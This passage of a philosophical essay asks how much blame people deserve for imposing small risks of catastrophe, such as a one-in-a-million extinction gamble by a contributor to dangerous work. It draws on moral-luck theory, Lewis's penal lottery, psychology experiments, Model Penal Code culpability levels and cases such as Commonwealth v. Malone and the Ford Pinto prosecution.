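Smith's solution is that people have a right against risks whose harm would not need a special explanation, which is the same test Smith uses to decide which risks an agent may ignore. This right covers Russian roulette with any number of revolvers but not making toast. Smith also suggests that the person making toast would be less responsible for a neighbour's death in a fire caused partly by faulty wiring, while the roulette player would be fully responsible for the sleeper's death. Since the contributor's gamble, as stipulated, resembles a random draw, it infringes the rights of everyone alive even if nobody dies.

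The main objection to Smith's view concerns large groups. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that the river harms someone. A second version of the case adds fences and penalties for trespassing but keeps the probabilities the same. Any injury downstream would then need a special explanation, so dumping in the river might infringe nobody's rights, while dumping in the pond still infringes the neighbour's. On Smith's view, the river would then be the better choice, even though dumping there is more than 600 times as likely to harm someone. Smith accepts this and says that anyone who disagrees must appeal to something other than rights, such as expected harm.

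The right Smith describes also provides no measure of how serious each infringement is. Smith allows that Russian roulette with more revolvers may be less bad than the ordinary game. The contributor infringes a million times as many people's rights as the shooter, but each infringement may be far less serious.

### The drivers

Whether the contributor would be more to blame if people did die is a question about *outcome luck*, the factors beyond an agent's control that determine an act's results. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made it a central topic in moral philosophy in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will have only a minor lapse to regret. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he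 can't control whether a child runs into the road.

In Williams's example, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. He will feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a spectator doesn't feel, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. Agent-regret can be appropriate even when blame isn't, so the pain that Nagel's driver feels may be partly agent-regret and is not by itself evidence that he deserves more blame.

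The puzzle comes from the *control principle*, which says that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control. This seems obvious, but it also seems obvious that a negligent driver who kills a child is more to blame than one who doesn't. Legal penalties can differ too. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison.

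David Enoch and Andrei Marmor defend the control principle in *The Case against Moral Luck* (2007). They distinguish blameworthiness from reactions that are easily mistaken for blame. For instance, a driver who has killed a child may owe the family an apology and compensation without being more blameworthy than an equally careless driver who hit nobody. Enoch also concludes that if luck makes no difference to blameworthiness, there is always some reason against letting it affect people's legal position, though other reasons may outweigh this one. Herstein discusses this conclusion in *Legal Luck*.

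Michael Zimmerman, another critic of outcome luck, distinguishes *how much* a person is to blame from *how many things* they are to blame for. The driver who kills a child is to blame for a death as well as for careless driving, but is no more to blame than the other driver. Similarly, a contributor would be equally blameworthy whether their gamble killed all 8.2 billion people or nobody, but they would be to blame for those deaths only if they happened. If Zimmerman is right, we can't measure how blameworthy people are by counting deaths, even actual ones. The shooter is to blame for 8,200 deaths, but is so blameworthy because of the decision to cause them.

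Robert Hartman argues in *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017) that luck in outcomes can affect how much blame a person deserves, just as luck in circumstances can. Of three would-be assassins, one has a sneezing fit and never fires, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one kills the target. Most people would blame the assassin who hit the bird more than the one who sneezed, although only luck stopped the sneezer from firing. If luck can affect blame there, it is hard to see why the luck of hitting a bird instead of the target can't affect it too.

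A broader defence, which Herstein traces to Nagel and Williams, is that very little responsibility would remain if we removed luck from it. Upbringing, genes and circumstances affect even people's intentions, so if we took away everything they don't control, their agency would shrink to what Nagel called an "extensionless point". People also think of their lives in terms of what they have actually done, including their successes and failures. These are good reasons to doubt the strictest version of the control principle, but they don't show that a particular result, such as where a bullet lands, should affect blame.

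### Lewis's penal lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis tries to make sense of punishing successful crimes more severely than failed ones. He imagines Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and faces the death penalty for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence.

Lewis finds the usual justifications for punishing successful murder more severely than attempted murder inadequate. The extra penalty can't deter success separately from attempts, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a further choice about whether to succeed. It may pacify an angry public, but that doesn't make it just. Success is some evidence that a criminal tried wholeheartedly, but it is unreliable evidence, and we wouldn't think it fair to punish older criminals more severely even if they tended to try harder.

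Lewis does not accept that luck makes Dee more deserving of punishment either. He agrees that luck can make one person more wicked than another, for example when only one of two corruptible people is ever tempted. But those two people then act differently, while Dee and Dum act in the same way. This is also an objection to Hartman's comparison, since the assassin who sneezed never fired and the other two did.

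Lewis then offers a new justification. Suppose the law sentenced everyone who attempted murder to a *penal lottery*, with a risk of death equal to the risk they had imposed. Someone who gave their victim an 80% chance of dying would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. There is a historical precedent in decimation, in which each soldier in a mutinous regiment faced a one-in-ten chance of death. Lewis turns this lottery into the existing practice in six stages:

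1. The convict draws a straw on the steps of the gallows.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret until the court has convicted the defendant.
3. The official announces the result immediately, so everyone knows during the trial what a conviction would mean.
4. Convicts who win the lottery get a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously.
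5. Instead of drawing straws, the official re-enacts the crime with a stand-in victim. The convict dies if the stand-in does.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. The convict dies if the victim died, and otherwise gets the short sentence.

The sixth stage is how we already treat Dee and Dum. Lewis thinks none of the changes makes the system less just, so the existing practice is just if and only if the open lottery is.

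It is hard to say whether the lottery is just. In its favour, everyone guilty of the same crime faces the same odds, and people accept lotteries as a fair way to distribute burdens that they can't divide. Equal sentences don't guarantee equal suffering anyway, since one prisoner may develop lung cancer while another stays healthy. But equally guilty people deserve equal punishment, and here some die while others go free. Lewis thinks the defenders of the lottery have the better arguments, but he concludes that the practice is probably unjust, without being able to explain why.

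The main reply is that a victim's death, unlike a short straw, is connected to the crime. According to Bittner (2008), in *Punishment for Criminal Attempts*, people are to blame for a death when what they intended or foresaw is connected to what resulted. Dee intended to kill and did kill, so the connection is clear. Lewis could answer that Dum intended a death just as much, and that only luck prevented the connection. The lottery therefore hasn't resolved the disagreement about outcome luck.

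Lewis designed the lottery for malicious attempts on a single victim, but applying it to the three agents shows how far it departs from expected deaths. The shooter is certain to lose, and the manufacturer is practically certain to. The contributor has a one-in-a-million chance of losing, and already faces that chance without any court as one of the 8.2 billion people at risk. Although the expected deaths are the same in all three cases, the expected punishments could be equal only if the penalty for killing everyone were a million times worse than the penalty for killing 8,200 people, and no punishment is that severe.

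### What the denial of luck implies

If outcome luck makes no difference to blame, the contributor can seem as blameworthy as the shooter. The argument is that if the gamble ended in extinction, the contributor would have killed 8.2 billion people and would deserve at least as much blame as the shooter. Only luck separates that case from the one where nobody dies, so the contributor deserves the same blame in both.

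The first step of this argument relies on the 8.2 billion deaths, but a later step requires that results don't matter. Anyone who rejects outcome luck has to judge the unlucky contributor by the gamble alone, just as they would the lucky one. The two are equally blameworthy, but that could just as well mean that the unlucky contributor deserves *less* blame than we would have thought.

On this view, the shooter is morally equal to someone who tries to shoot the same 8,200 people with the same determination but whose guns all jam. Neither that person nor the lucky contributor has killed anyone, but the would-be shooter tried to make sure that 8,200 people died, while the contributor took a gamble that would almost certainly kill no one. This difference was under their control, so the control principle allows us to blame them differently.

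A defender who holds that the contributor is as much to blame as the shooter also needs the premise that blame for a gamble is proportional to its expected deaths. One argument for this premise, from the denial of luck, assumes what it is meant to prove. Imagine a million planets, each with 8.2 billion people and one contributor who takes the gamble. On average, one planet dies. If luck makes no difference, all million contributors are equally to blame, and if they share the blame for 8.2 billion killings, each is to blame for 8,200. But there is about a 37% chance that no planet dies, which leaves no killings to share the blame for. The total blame stays the same in that case only if it depends on expected deaths instead of actual ones, which is the premise itself.

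Lewis partly supports the defender, since he agrees that it is just to punish someone who imposed an 80% risk more than someone who imposed a 40% risk. But he notes that dangerous conduct is a better measure for deterrence and public condemnation than for desert, which might depend on wickedness instead. The comparison also doesn't establish that blame is proportional to risk down to one in a million, or that it adds up across victims.

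People who accept outcome luck can't defend the comparison either. If blame were proportional to the number of people killed, the contributor would have a one-in-a-million chance of deserving a million times as much blame as the shooter, so the contributor's expected blame would equal the shooter's. But the blame the contributor actually deserves would depend on the outcome. If nobody dies, the contributor deserves some blame for the gamble and none for any deaths.

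### How people judge lucky and unlucky agents

Cushman tested how much results affect judgements of blame and of wrongness. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought she would burn it, and whether the hand was burned. There were eight such stories, each with eight versions, and every participant read one version of each. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the agents' behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame they deserved.

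The outcome explained only 3% of the variation in ratings of wrongness but 22% of the variation in ratings of blame. The agent's beliefs explained the most variation in both, 62% for wrongness and 50% for blame. This fits the idea that two people can act equally wrongly yet deserve different amounts of blame, which is what critics of premise 3 need. But no participant read the same story with both endings, so none could directly compare a lucky agent with an unlucky one.

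Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* allows that comparison. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 participants each read one version. In another, 95 participants read both and rated the two mothers separately. The table gives the outcome's effect as a standardized difference between the average ratings (Cohen's d), for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

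| Judgement | Effect when people read one version | Effect when people read both | Share of people reading both who rated the mothers equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effect on blame shrank by more than a third when people saw both cases, and the great majority blamed the mothers equally. Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern with a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is harmless. Of 320 people who read both, 83% assigned equal blame, but only 55% assigned equal punishment.

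Kneer and Machery also investigated why the outcome affects the judgments of people who read only one version. Among 566 participants, those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. They were also more likely to say that the mother should have recognized the danger. Kneer and Machery attribute this to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how likely something was once it has happened. On their interpretation, people blame the unlucky mother more because they overestimate the risk she took, not because she was unlucky.

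The contributor's probability is stipulated to be one in a million whatever happens, so an accident would not be a reason to raise the estimate, as it could be if the probability were unknown. If results affect blame mainly by changing people's estimates of the risk, they should make little difference once everyone knows the true probability.

Later studies mostly support this explanation. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. Harmful results made the harm seem more probable in retrospect, so people judged the agents more negligent and more culpable. *They should have known better* reports two studies of judgements about a driver, the second with 341 participants. The result affected blame only slightly, mostly by changing how negligent the driver seemed, but it affected punishment substantially.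 Nobes (2023) likewise found that people usually assigned severe punishments only when the agent was negligent and the result was bad.

Researchers still disagree about whether blame belongs with wrongness, as Kneer and Machery found, or with punishment, as Cushman's theory predicts. The wording of their questions may explain part of the difference. Cushman asked how much "blame" an agent deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the agent was. Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings by various researchers suggesting that outcomes affect answers to Cushman's question more.

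The experiments also differ from the contributor's case. The mother and the toymaker believe that everything will be fine, while the contributor knows the odds. The accidents also kill at most three people. More importantly, the experiments compare careless people whose luck differed. None compares someone who took a small risk of killing many people with someone who killed fewer for certain. If people blame lucky and unlucky agents equally, that supports treating the two possible contributors alike, but it is not evidence that people would blame either of them as much as the shooter.

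### No one to judge afterwards

After an ordinary killing, other people can hold the killer to account for the death. Extinction would kill everyone, including the contributor, so nobody would be left to blame anyone or feel agent-regret. People can therefore judge a contributor only before the outcome is known or after the danger has passed without killing everyone. Extinction has not happened in either case, so even people who believe that results matter cannot point to its deaths as a reason for more blame.

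A policy of waiting to see what happens would therefore never hold a contributor responsible for extinction. It could also make people too lenient towards those who take such gambles. If people rate a danger as smaller when they know it caused no harm, survivors will tend to underestimate the risks they survived. A harmless outcome is weak evidence that a gamble was safe, since even a 1% risk of extinction would leave everyone alive 99% of the time.

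## What the agent knew and intended

The shooter wants people to die, while the contributor hopes that nobody will. This difference does not depend on luck in the outcome, so even people who think such luck is irrelevant to blame can use it against premise 3, the claim that equally wrong acts make their agents equally blameworthy. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons (2014) notes that a defendant's mental state is crucial to how serious a crime is, and sometimes to whether there was a crime at all.

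The best-known ranking of mental states comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. The text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* defines four mental states, which run from most to least culpable, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains:

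- People cause a result *purposely* if causing it is their conscious object.
- They cause it *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- They cause it *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- They cause it *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

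The same number of expected deaths can occur at every level. Each of these dam operators does something with 8,200 expected deaths:

| Mental state | What the operator does |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | blows up the dam to drown the 8,200 people in the valley |
| Knowledge | opens the floodgates to save the turbines, aware that the 8,200 people in the valley will drown |
| Recklessness | keeps the reservoir full to sell more power, aware of a 50% chance that the dam will burst and drown 16,400 people |
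| Negligence | keeps the reservoir full without noticing obvious cracks, which create the same 50% chance |
| None of these | keeps the reservoir full when no inspection could have revealed the cracks |

A person can act with the purpose of killing however small the chance that anyone will die. A malicious engineer might take the contributor's gamble in the hope that it will kill everyone. If everyone died, the malicious engineer would have killed them on purpose, while the contributor would have been reckless at most. Mott observes in *Punishing Risk* that American criminal law considers the level of risk when punishing unintended harms, but not when punishing intended ones. Anyone who thinks the malicious engineer is more to blame than the contributor has to reject premise 3, or premise 2 if they think the intention makes the act itself more wrong.

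A defender of the argument from expected deaths could replace the shooter with the operator who opens the floodgates. The operator doesn't want anybody to drown, so the operator and the contributor no longer differ in intention. They still differ in knowledge, because the operator is practically certain that 8,200 people will die, while the contributor is practically certain that nobody will.

A more radical response, from the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, is to abolish the ranking and treat recklessness as the only kind of criminal culpability. As Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined*, they think a person should act only if the interests he is trying to advance, discounted by the probability of advancing them, outweigh the risks to others as he estimates them. On this view, the contributor and the floodgate operator are culpable for the same reason, since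 each chose an act with 8,200 expected deaths and nothing good enough to outweigh them. But this test covers only whether a choice is culpable, so a defender who thinks the two are *equally* culpable must add that culpability grows in proportion to expected deaths, which is the point in dispute.

### Knowing that somebody will die

The Code's definition of knowledge seems to fit the manufacturer, who is practically certain that the product will kill about 8,200 people. But it also seems to fit many respectable businesses. Linder (1994), in *Fatal Subtraction*, reports that American construction employers openly said they were "expected" to kill three workers on a large project, based on their insurance premiums, and called one death for every three-quarters of a mile of new tunnel "acceptable". At that rate, someone who starts a 15-mile tunnel should expect 20 deaths, and if the deaths are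 independent, the chance that nobody dies is about two in a billion. Yet few people would say the builder murdered 20 people.

Simons tackled this problem in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), which Helmreich and Pritchard (2021), in *Against the odds*, call the first in-depth analysis of it that they know of. He distinguishes *individualized knowledge*, which is awareness that an act will probably harm a particular victim, from *statistical knowledge*, which is awareness that an activity or a series of acts will very probably harm someone or other. His cases include these four:

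- Clara runs over a man in the road, aware that this will harm him.
- Agatha builds a tunnel with proper care, aware that some workers will almost certainly die anyway.
- Bertha builds a tunnel with the same awareness but takes less care than she should.
- Eleanor, whose case comes from the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish, carries on building although this will crush a worker who is trapped.

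Clara and Eleanor have individualized knowledge, while Agatha and Bertha have only statistical knowledge. Agatha's tunnel may kill more people than Eleanor does, and both women are practically certain that their work will lead to deaths. Even so, Eleanor seems to have done something terrible, while Agatha may have done nothing wrong.

Simons defends two principles on which the scale of an activity does not by itself make an agent more culpable. Scale can't make Agatha culpable if the risks she takes are justified, and it alone can't make Bertha as culpable as a knowing killer. To see their appeal, suppose 1,000 small builders each have one project with a 0.5% chance of killing a worker, and none of them expects a death. If a single company bought all the projects and ran them in the same way, the chance of at least one death would be about 99.3%, so the company would have statistical knowledge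 that the small builders lacked. It would be strange if the purchase alone turned acceptable building into knowing killing.

Scale can change what counts as proper care, though. A company with 1,000 projects can study its accidents and spread the cost of new safety equipment, which a small builder may be unable to do. The large company might therefore be careless if it kept building in the same way. It would then be to blame for failing to take precautions it could afford, not simply for being large.

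Linder's history also suggests that builders like Bertha can easily pass for builders like Agatha. In the early twentieth century, fatality rates in American coal mines were almost three times as high as in British ones, so many of the deaths that American mine owners could predict were avoidable. An engineering journal of the time admitted that safe builders were at a disadvantage when bidding for work. An employer may be right that some deaths are inevitable and still be responsible for many others that could have been prevented.

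Simons has a separate principle for highly concentrated risks, which explains why Clara and Eleanor are so much worse. Killing one person to save five and imposing a 20% risk of death on one person to save one both involve 0.2 expected deaths for each life saved. Someone who imposed the 20% risk on five occasions would, on average, kill one person and save five. Simons nevertheless thinks that knowingly killing the one person for certain is much harder to justify, because the risk is concentrated. Ex ante contractualists would agree, since a person facing certain death has a stronger complaint than one facing a 20% risk. Participants in experiments by Ryazanov and colleagues seem less sensitive to this difference, because they judged a chance of killing several people much like the certainty of killing fewer.

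Simons makes an exception for extremely unjustifiable risks. Someone who imposes such a risk can be highly culpable without knowing whom it will harm.

### Applying the principles to the manufacturer and the contributor

The manufacturer has only statistical knowledge. It is like Agatha if the product does enough good and nobody could make it safer at a reasonable cost, and like Bertha if a cheap design change would save most of the 8,200 people. It is not like Clara in either case, because each customer faces only a one-in-a-million risk.

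The contributor doesn't even have statistical knowledge that somebody will die, and the risk is spread just as widely across people. The principles about scale don't make the contributor culpable either. If the contributor is gravely culpable, it must be because the risk falls under the exception for extremely unjustifiable risks.

Whether the contributor's gamble qualifies depends on how we measure unjustifiability. If we divide the risk by the benefit, the gamble qualifies because the contributor's work has no benefits that count. But so does a pointless drive around the block, which has a tiny chance of killing someone and achieves nothing. Subtracting the expected benefit from the expected harm is more plausible. The drive then has a trivial excess of harm, while the gamble has an excess of 8,200 expected deaths.

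This puts the contributor under the exception, but it makes expected deaths relevant to blame again. It also conflicts with the idea that scale doesn't matter, because selling a useless and slightly dangerous product to 8.2 billion people creates 8.2 billion times as much excess harm as selling it to one. People who accept Simons's principles can therefore consider the contributor highly culpable, but they have to explain why numbers matter for pointless risks but not for a careless tunnel builder.

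### Two bus companies

Judge Learned Hand set out a formula for negligence in an American case from 1947. Someone who injures another person was negligent if the burden of preventing the harm was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. The contributor does very badly by this standard. If a life is worth $10 million, 8,200 expected deaths come to $82 billion, while the burden of giving up the work is the loss of one engineer's job.

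Helmreich and Pritchard argue that such calculations cannot show whether somebody took care to avoid harm. They imagine a bus company, Breakout, whose buses' brakes fail completely in a rare combination of temperature, air pressure and humidity. This affects at most one ride in 10,000, and safer brakes would almost halve the company's profits, so Breakout passes Hand's test. It then buys a car service and finds that the occasional bus crash leads customers to switch to its cars. It keeps running the buses in the hope of more crashes.

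A second company, Flakeout, runs buses with the same brakes. Its researchers think they have found a way to install safer ones at no cost, but the board refuses to hear them out because the current business plan works well enough. Breakout intends the injuries and Flakeout is indifferent to them, though both impose the same risk as a company that deeply regrets its accidents. Helmreich and Pritchard conclude that a low probability of harm doesn't show that anyone took care.

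Helmreich and Pritchard argue against the view that motives are irrelevant as long as the conduct strikes the right balance between costs and benefits. On that view, a dentist who enjoys causing pain may still be a good dentist. They give the example of a surgeon who takes pills that cure her fatigue but make her black out for about two seconds a week. The pills reduce the harm she does overall, but if she blacks out while operating and injures a patient, she has been negligent and can't defend herself by citing her improved average. They also cite a 1962 case in which a ship's captain learned that a crewman was missing and probably overboard but did not turn back. The court held that he should have searched, even though he had no reasonable means of saving the man.

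These examples suggest that due care requires trying not to harm people. Helmreich and Pritchard say that agents take the *effortful stance* if they are disposed to ensure they either reasonably expect to harm nobody or are removing whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. A careful truck driver can reasonably expect each trip to be safe, even if a career of driving will almost certainly injure someone. The driver also brakes as soon as a pedestrian steps into the road. But the owner of a large fleet can't expect a year without injuries, and isn't driving the trucks, so can't brake to prevent them.

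To explain how a company can still take care, Helmreich and Pritchard propose a *modal* account of risk, on which the risk of a harm depends on how much the world would have to change for the harm to occur. Suppose Breakout can either replace its brakes with ones that fail in only half of the dangerous weather conditions, or install a system that detects those conditions and brings the bus safely to a stop. The warning system might fail as often as the better brakes, but if it works as designed, nobody gets hurt, so an accident would mean that something had gone wrong. The better brakes would make accidents less frequent, but only the warning system reduces the modal risk. Smith's test of whether a harm would need a special explanation is closely related.

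Under the modal account, a company must improve a safeguard it has installed once the safeguard fails at a regular and predictable rate, because those failures are then part of how the world normally works.

One of Helmreich and Pritchard's examples closely matches the manufacturer's case. A firm sells a snack that kills anyone with an undetectable gene carried by one person in a million. The snack kills these people even when nothing goes wrong. Helmreich and Pritchard think the firm accepts the deaths and therefore fails to take due care. By that reasoning, the manufacturer acts worse than a tunnel builder who puts up nets to catch falling workers, even if the nets fail so often that just as many people die.

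The account is less definite about the contributor. If the gamble works like a random draw, nothing has to go wrong for everybody to die, so the modal risk is high. But the contributor reasonably expects to harm nobody, and Helmreich and Pritchard think this is usually enough for an individual at a given moment. They also hold that the care people owe depends on how severe the harm would be. Requiring more than long odds when everyone's life is at stake seems consistent with this, but their examples about individuals involve truck drivers and surgeons, not people who could cause extinction.

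*Three conceptions of risk* examines how the modal account handles uncertainty and change, and concludes that the account is unacceptable in any normative theory of decision-making. Helmreich and Pritchard themselves concede that safeguards aimed at preventing all harm may sometimes lead to more deaths than safeguards that only make harm less likely. If Breakout's warning system failed so often that the better brakes would save more passengers, choosing the warning system would be hard to justify to those passengers. Helmreich and Pritchard's criticism of probability as a sign of care still holds. An engineer who does everything possible to prevent a catastrophe and one who never thinks about it may leave humanity with the same one-in-a-million risk, but the careless one still deserves more blame.

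### A revolver and a Ford Pinto

The law sometimes treats extreme recklessness as murder. In February 1945, in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, 17-year-old James Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his 13-year-old friend William Long, who told him to go ahead. Malone held a revolver containing one bullet against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. A jury convicted Malone of second-degree murder, and the court sentenced him to between five and ten years in prison.

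In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder. Like the jury, the court accepted that he had not meant to kill Long. But the crime required malice, not an intention to kill, and the court found malice in his callous disregard of the likely effects of what he did. It described those effects as "at least sixty per cent certain", which fits three trigger pulls with one of five chambers loaded. The opinion also cites an example from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who considered it murder to coolly fire a gun into a crowd and kill someone, even with no particular victim in mind. The Model Penal Code similarly treats a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life.

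Malone's game had 0.6 expected deaths, compared with the contributor's 8,200, but it was 600,000 times as likely to kill someone, and the court's reasoning relies on death being likely. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011) quotes an Alaska decision that reserves this kind of murder for acts whose objective risk of death or serious injury is "very high". It also quotes a Texas court that considers both the probability and the magnitude of the potential harm, which could cover a tiny chance of an enormous harm. But these decisions are about ordinary homicides and offer little guidance on extinction.

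Murder also requires a death, so if Malone had stopped after two pulls, he would have faced a much less serious charge. Lewis's penal lottery was meant to make sense of this kind of difference.

A prosecution of the Ford Motor Company ended differently. On 10 August 1978, a vehicle hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana, and the Pinto burst into flames. Three teenagers, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, died of their burns. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jury deliberates in Ford Pinto case* called it the first criminal liability trial against a major corporation. *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002) reports that the jury found Ford not guilty on all three counts in 1980.

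According to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017), the jurors could consider only whether Ford had recklessly dragged out a recall that began 41 days before the crash, not whether it had been reckless to design and sell the car. The verdict therefore doesn't show that criminal law excuses companies whose products predictably kill people. Jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree that Indiana's homicide law required. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a civil case about another Pinto fire, a California appeal court upheld punitive damages against the company.

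The two criminal verdicts fit Simons's view that concentrated risks are especially culpable, because Malone put one boy in extreme danger while Ford exposed a great many drivers to a small risk. But they are weak evidence for it, since they come from different states and decades, and jurors may find it easier to convict a person holding a gun than a company. Helmreich and Pritchard think public outrage at companies that calmly accept a number of deaths is at least partly justified.

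### Whose probability counts

The contributor believes the risk is one in a million, and the evidence supports that figure. In real cases, people's beliefs about a risk can differ from what the evidence supports. Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the one in firing position and did not expect the gun to go off. If he was telling the truth, he thought the risk was close to zero, but the court used a figure of 60%.

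*Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* explains that American courts measure risk objectively but also require culpability, a separate element that concerns the defendant. An objective probability can't be the probability given every fact about the world because, as Helmreich and Pritchard point out, whatever happened would then have been certain to happen (leaving aside truly random events). Malone's third shot would have been certain to fire, and a contributor whose work turned out to be harmless would never have imposed any risk.

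The Model Penal Code assesses a reckless person's conduct in light of "the circumstances known to him". One way to apply this is to ask how likely the harm was given what the agent knew, even if the agent drew the wrong conclusion. Malone knew that the gun held a bullet and that he was pulling the trigger repeatedly. If an engineer has seen the same test results as everyone else, her confidence in them doesn't lower the risk.

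Alexander and Ferzan instead judge blame by the agent's own estimate of the risk. Suppose two engineers do the same work with the same evidence, which supports a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. One is complacent and puts the risk at one in a billion, or 8.2 expected deaths. The other is worried and puts it at one in a thousand, or 8.2 million expected deaths. If blame is proportional to expected deaths by the agent's own estimate, the worried engineer is a million times as blameworthy as the complacent one, although their work endangers people equally. By that measure, people who publicly say that AI could cause human extinction while helping to build it would be especially blameworthy.

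Someone who goes ahead despite believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is willing to take an appalling risk, even if the belief is mistaken. Their attitude is worse than that of someone who would have stopped at a one-in-a-million chance. But it would be perverse to let people reduce their blame by refusing to worry. If the evidence determines how wrong it is to take the risk, the worried engineer and the complacent one act equally wrongly. Blameworthiness is a separate matter, and the worried engineer may still be more to blame. How much blame the complacent engineer deserves depends on why they were complacent.

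### When ignorance is no excuse

Some ignorance is deliberate. Flakeout's board doesn't know whether the safer brakes would work, but only because it refused to find out. Helmreich and Pritchard say that trying not to see how one's conduct may harm others is incompatible with due care. Similarly, under the Code, if a crime requires knowledge of some fact, being aware of a high probability of the fact is enough, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't exist.

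That rule is of limited use against the contributor, because one in a million isn't a high probability. But people who avoid looking into a risk often already believe enough to be reckless. Imagine an engineer who has an unread safety report on their desk. The engineer thinks there is a 99% chance that the report puts the risk of extinction from their work at one in a billion, and a 1% chance that it puts the risk at one in 10,000, and would trust either figure. The overall risk, by the engineer's own estimate, is

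(0.01 × 1/10,000) + (0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

An engineer who keeps working without opening the report knowingly takes the contributor's gamble. The engineer can't claim to have thought the risk was one in a billion merely because that was the most likely finding. It is hard to imagine a good excuse for not reading the report, since that would take only an afternoon, and stopping if the news is bad would reduce the expected deaths from about 8,200 to about 8.

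An engineer who never suspected that the work was dangerous has not consciously disregarded a risk, so under the Code they can't be reckless. They can still be negligent if a reasonable person in their position would have noticed the danger. This is like Miller's example of keeping sugar and arsenic in unlabelled jars, where the fault lies in an earlier failure to take precautions. It isn't obvious how much blame such a failure deserves. Forgetting to read a report is usually a minor lapse, and the person who forgets is equally careless whether the report concerns a printer fault or a global catastrophe. But people who work on something potentially catastrophic have a much stronger reason to check than people who repair printers, so the same forgetfulness is a more serious fault in them.

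Ignorance can also be blameless. Nobody can read everything, so most engineers have to rely on colleagues who know more about particular dangers. Experts may also reach very different estimates from the same evidence. An engineer who examines the evidence honestly and puts the risk at one in a billion isn't negligent just because others put it at one in a million, since negligence under the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. But an engineer who looked only for reasons to keep working would be hard to call careful.

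## Deaths that depend on one person and deaths that person causes

The contributor's work can kill people only if colleagues, executives and users also play their parts. Their actions affect the number of expected deaths calculated for the contributor only by changing the probability of the catastrophe. That number includes every death that depends on the contribution, whoever or whatever would cause that death.

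The number of deaths that depend on someone can differ from the number of people they kill, because they can kill a person who would have died anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells an example from Frances Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The prisoner's death doesn't depend on Franz, yet Franz clearly killed him, and Howard-Snyder thinks Hans's availability doesn't make the wrong any smaller. In the same way, if a second gunman had been waiting to kill the same 8,200 people, the number of deaths that depend on the shooter would fall from 8,200 to zero, but the shooter would hardly be less to blame.

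Deaths can also depend on someone who kills nobody. If the best charities can save a life for $5,000, a person who spends $41 million on a yacht could have saved 8,200 people instead. Those deaths depend on the purchase, but it would be strange to say that the buyer killed 8,200 people.

### Killing, enabling and failing to prevent

Someone's death can depend on another person in at least three ways:

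- Killing: Ada holds a man's head under water until he drowns.
- Enabling another to kill: Ben sells a gun to a customer who has said that he wants to shoot a rival, and the customer shoots him.
- Failing to prevent a death: Cleo watches a stranger drown and doesn't throw him the life preserver beside her.

If the customer could not have found another weapon and nobody else was near the stranger, one death depends on each of them. (Many philosophers use "enabling" more narrowly, for removing a barrier to harm, such as pulling away a firefighter's net while someone is falling towards it. Philippa Foot classed this as allowing harm, Warren Quinn as doing it, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland as something in between.)

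The usual argument for a moral difference appeals to rights. Foot held that killing violates a right against interference, while failing to save someone violates at most a right to aid. She thought interference generally needs a stronger justification than failing to aid. Quinn tried to explain why by arguing that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community.

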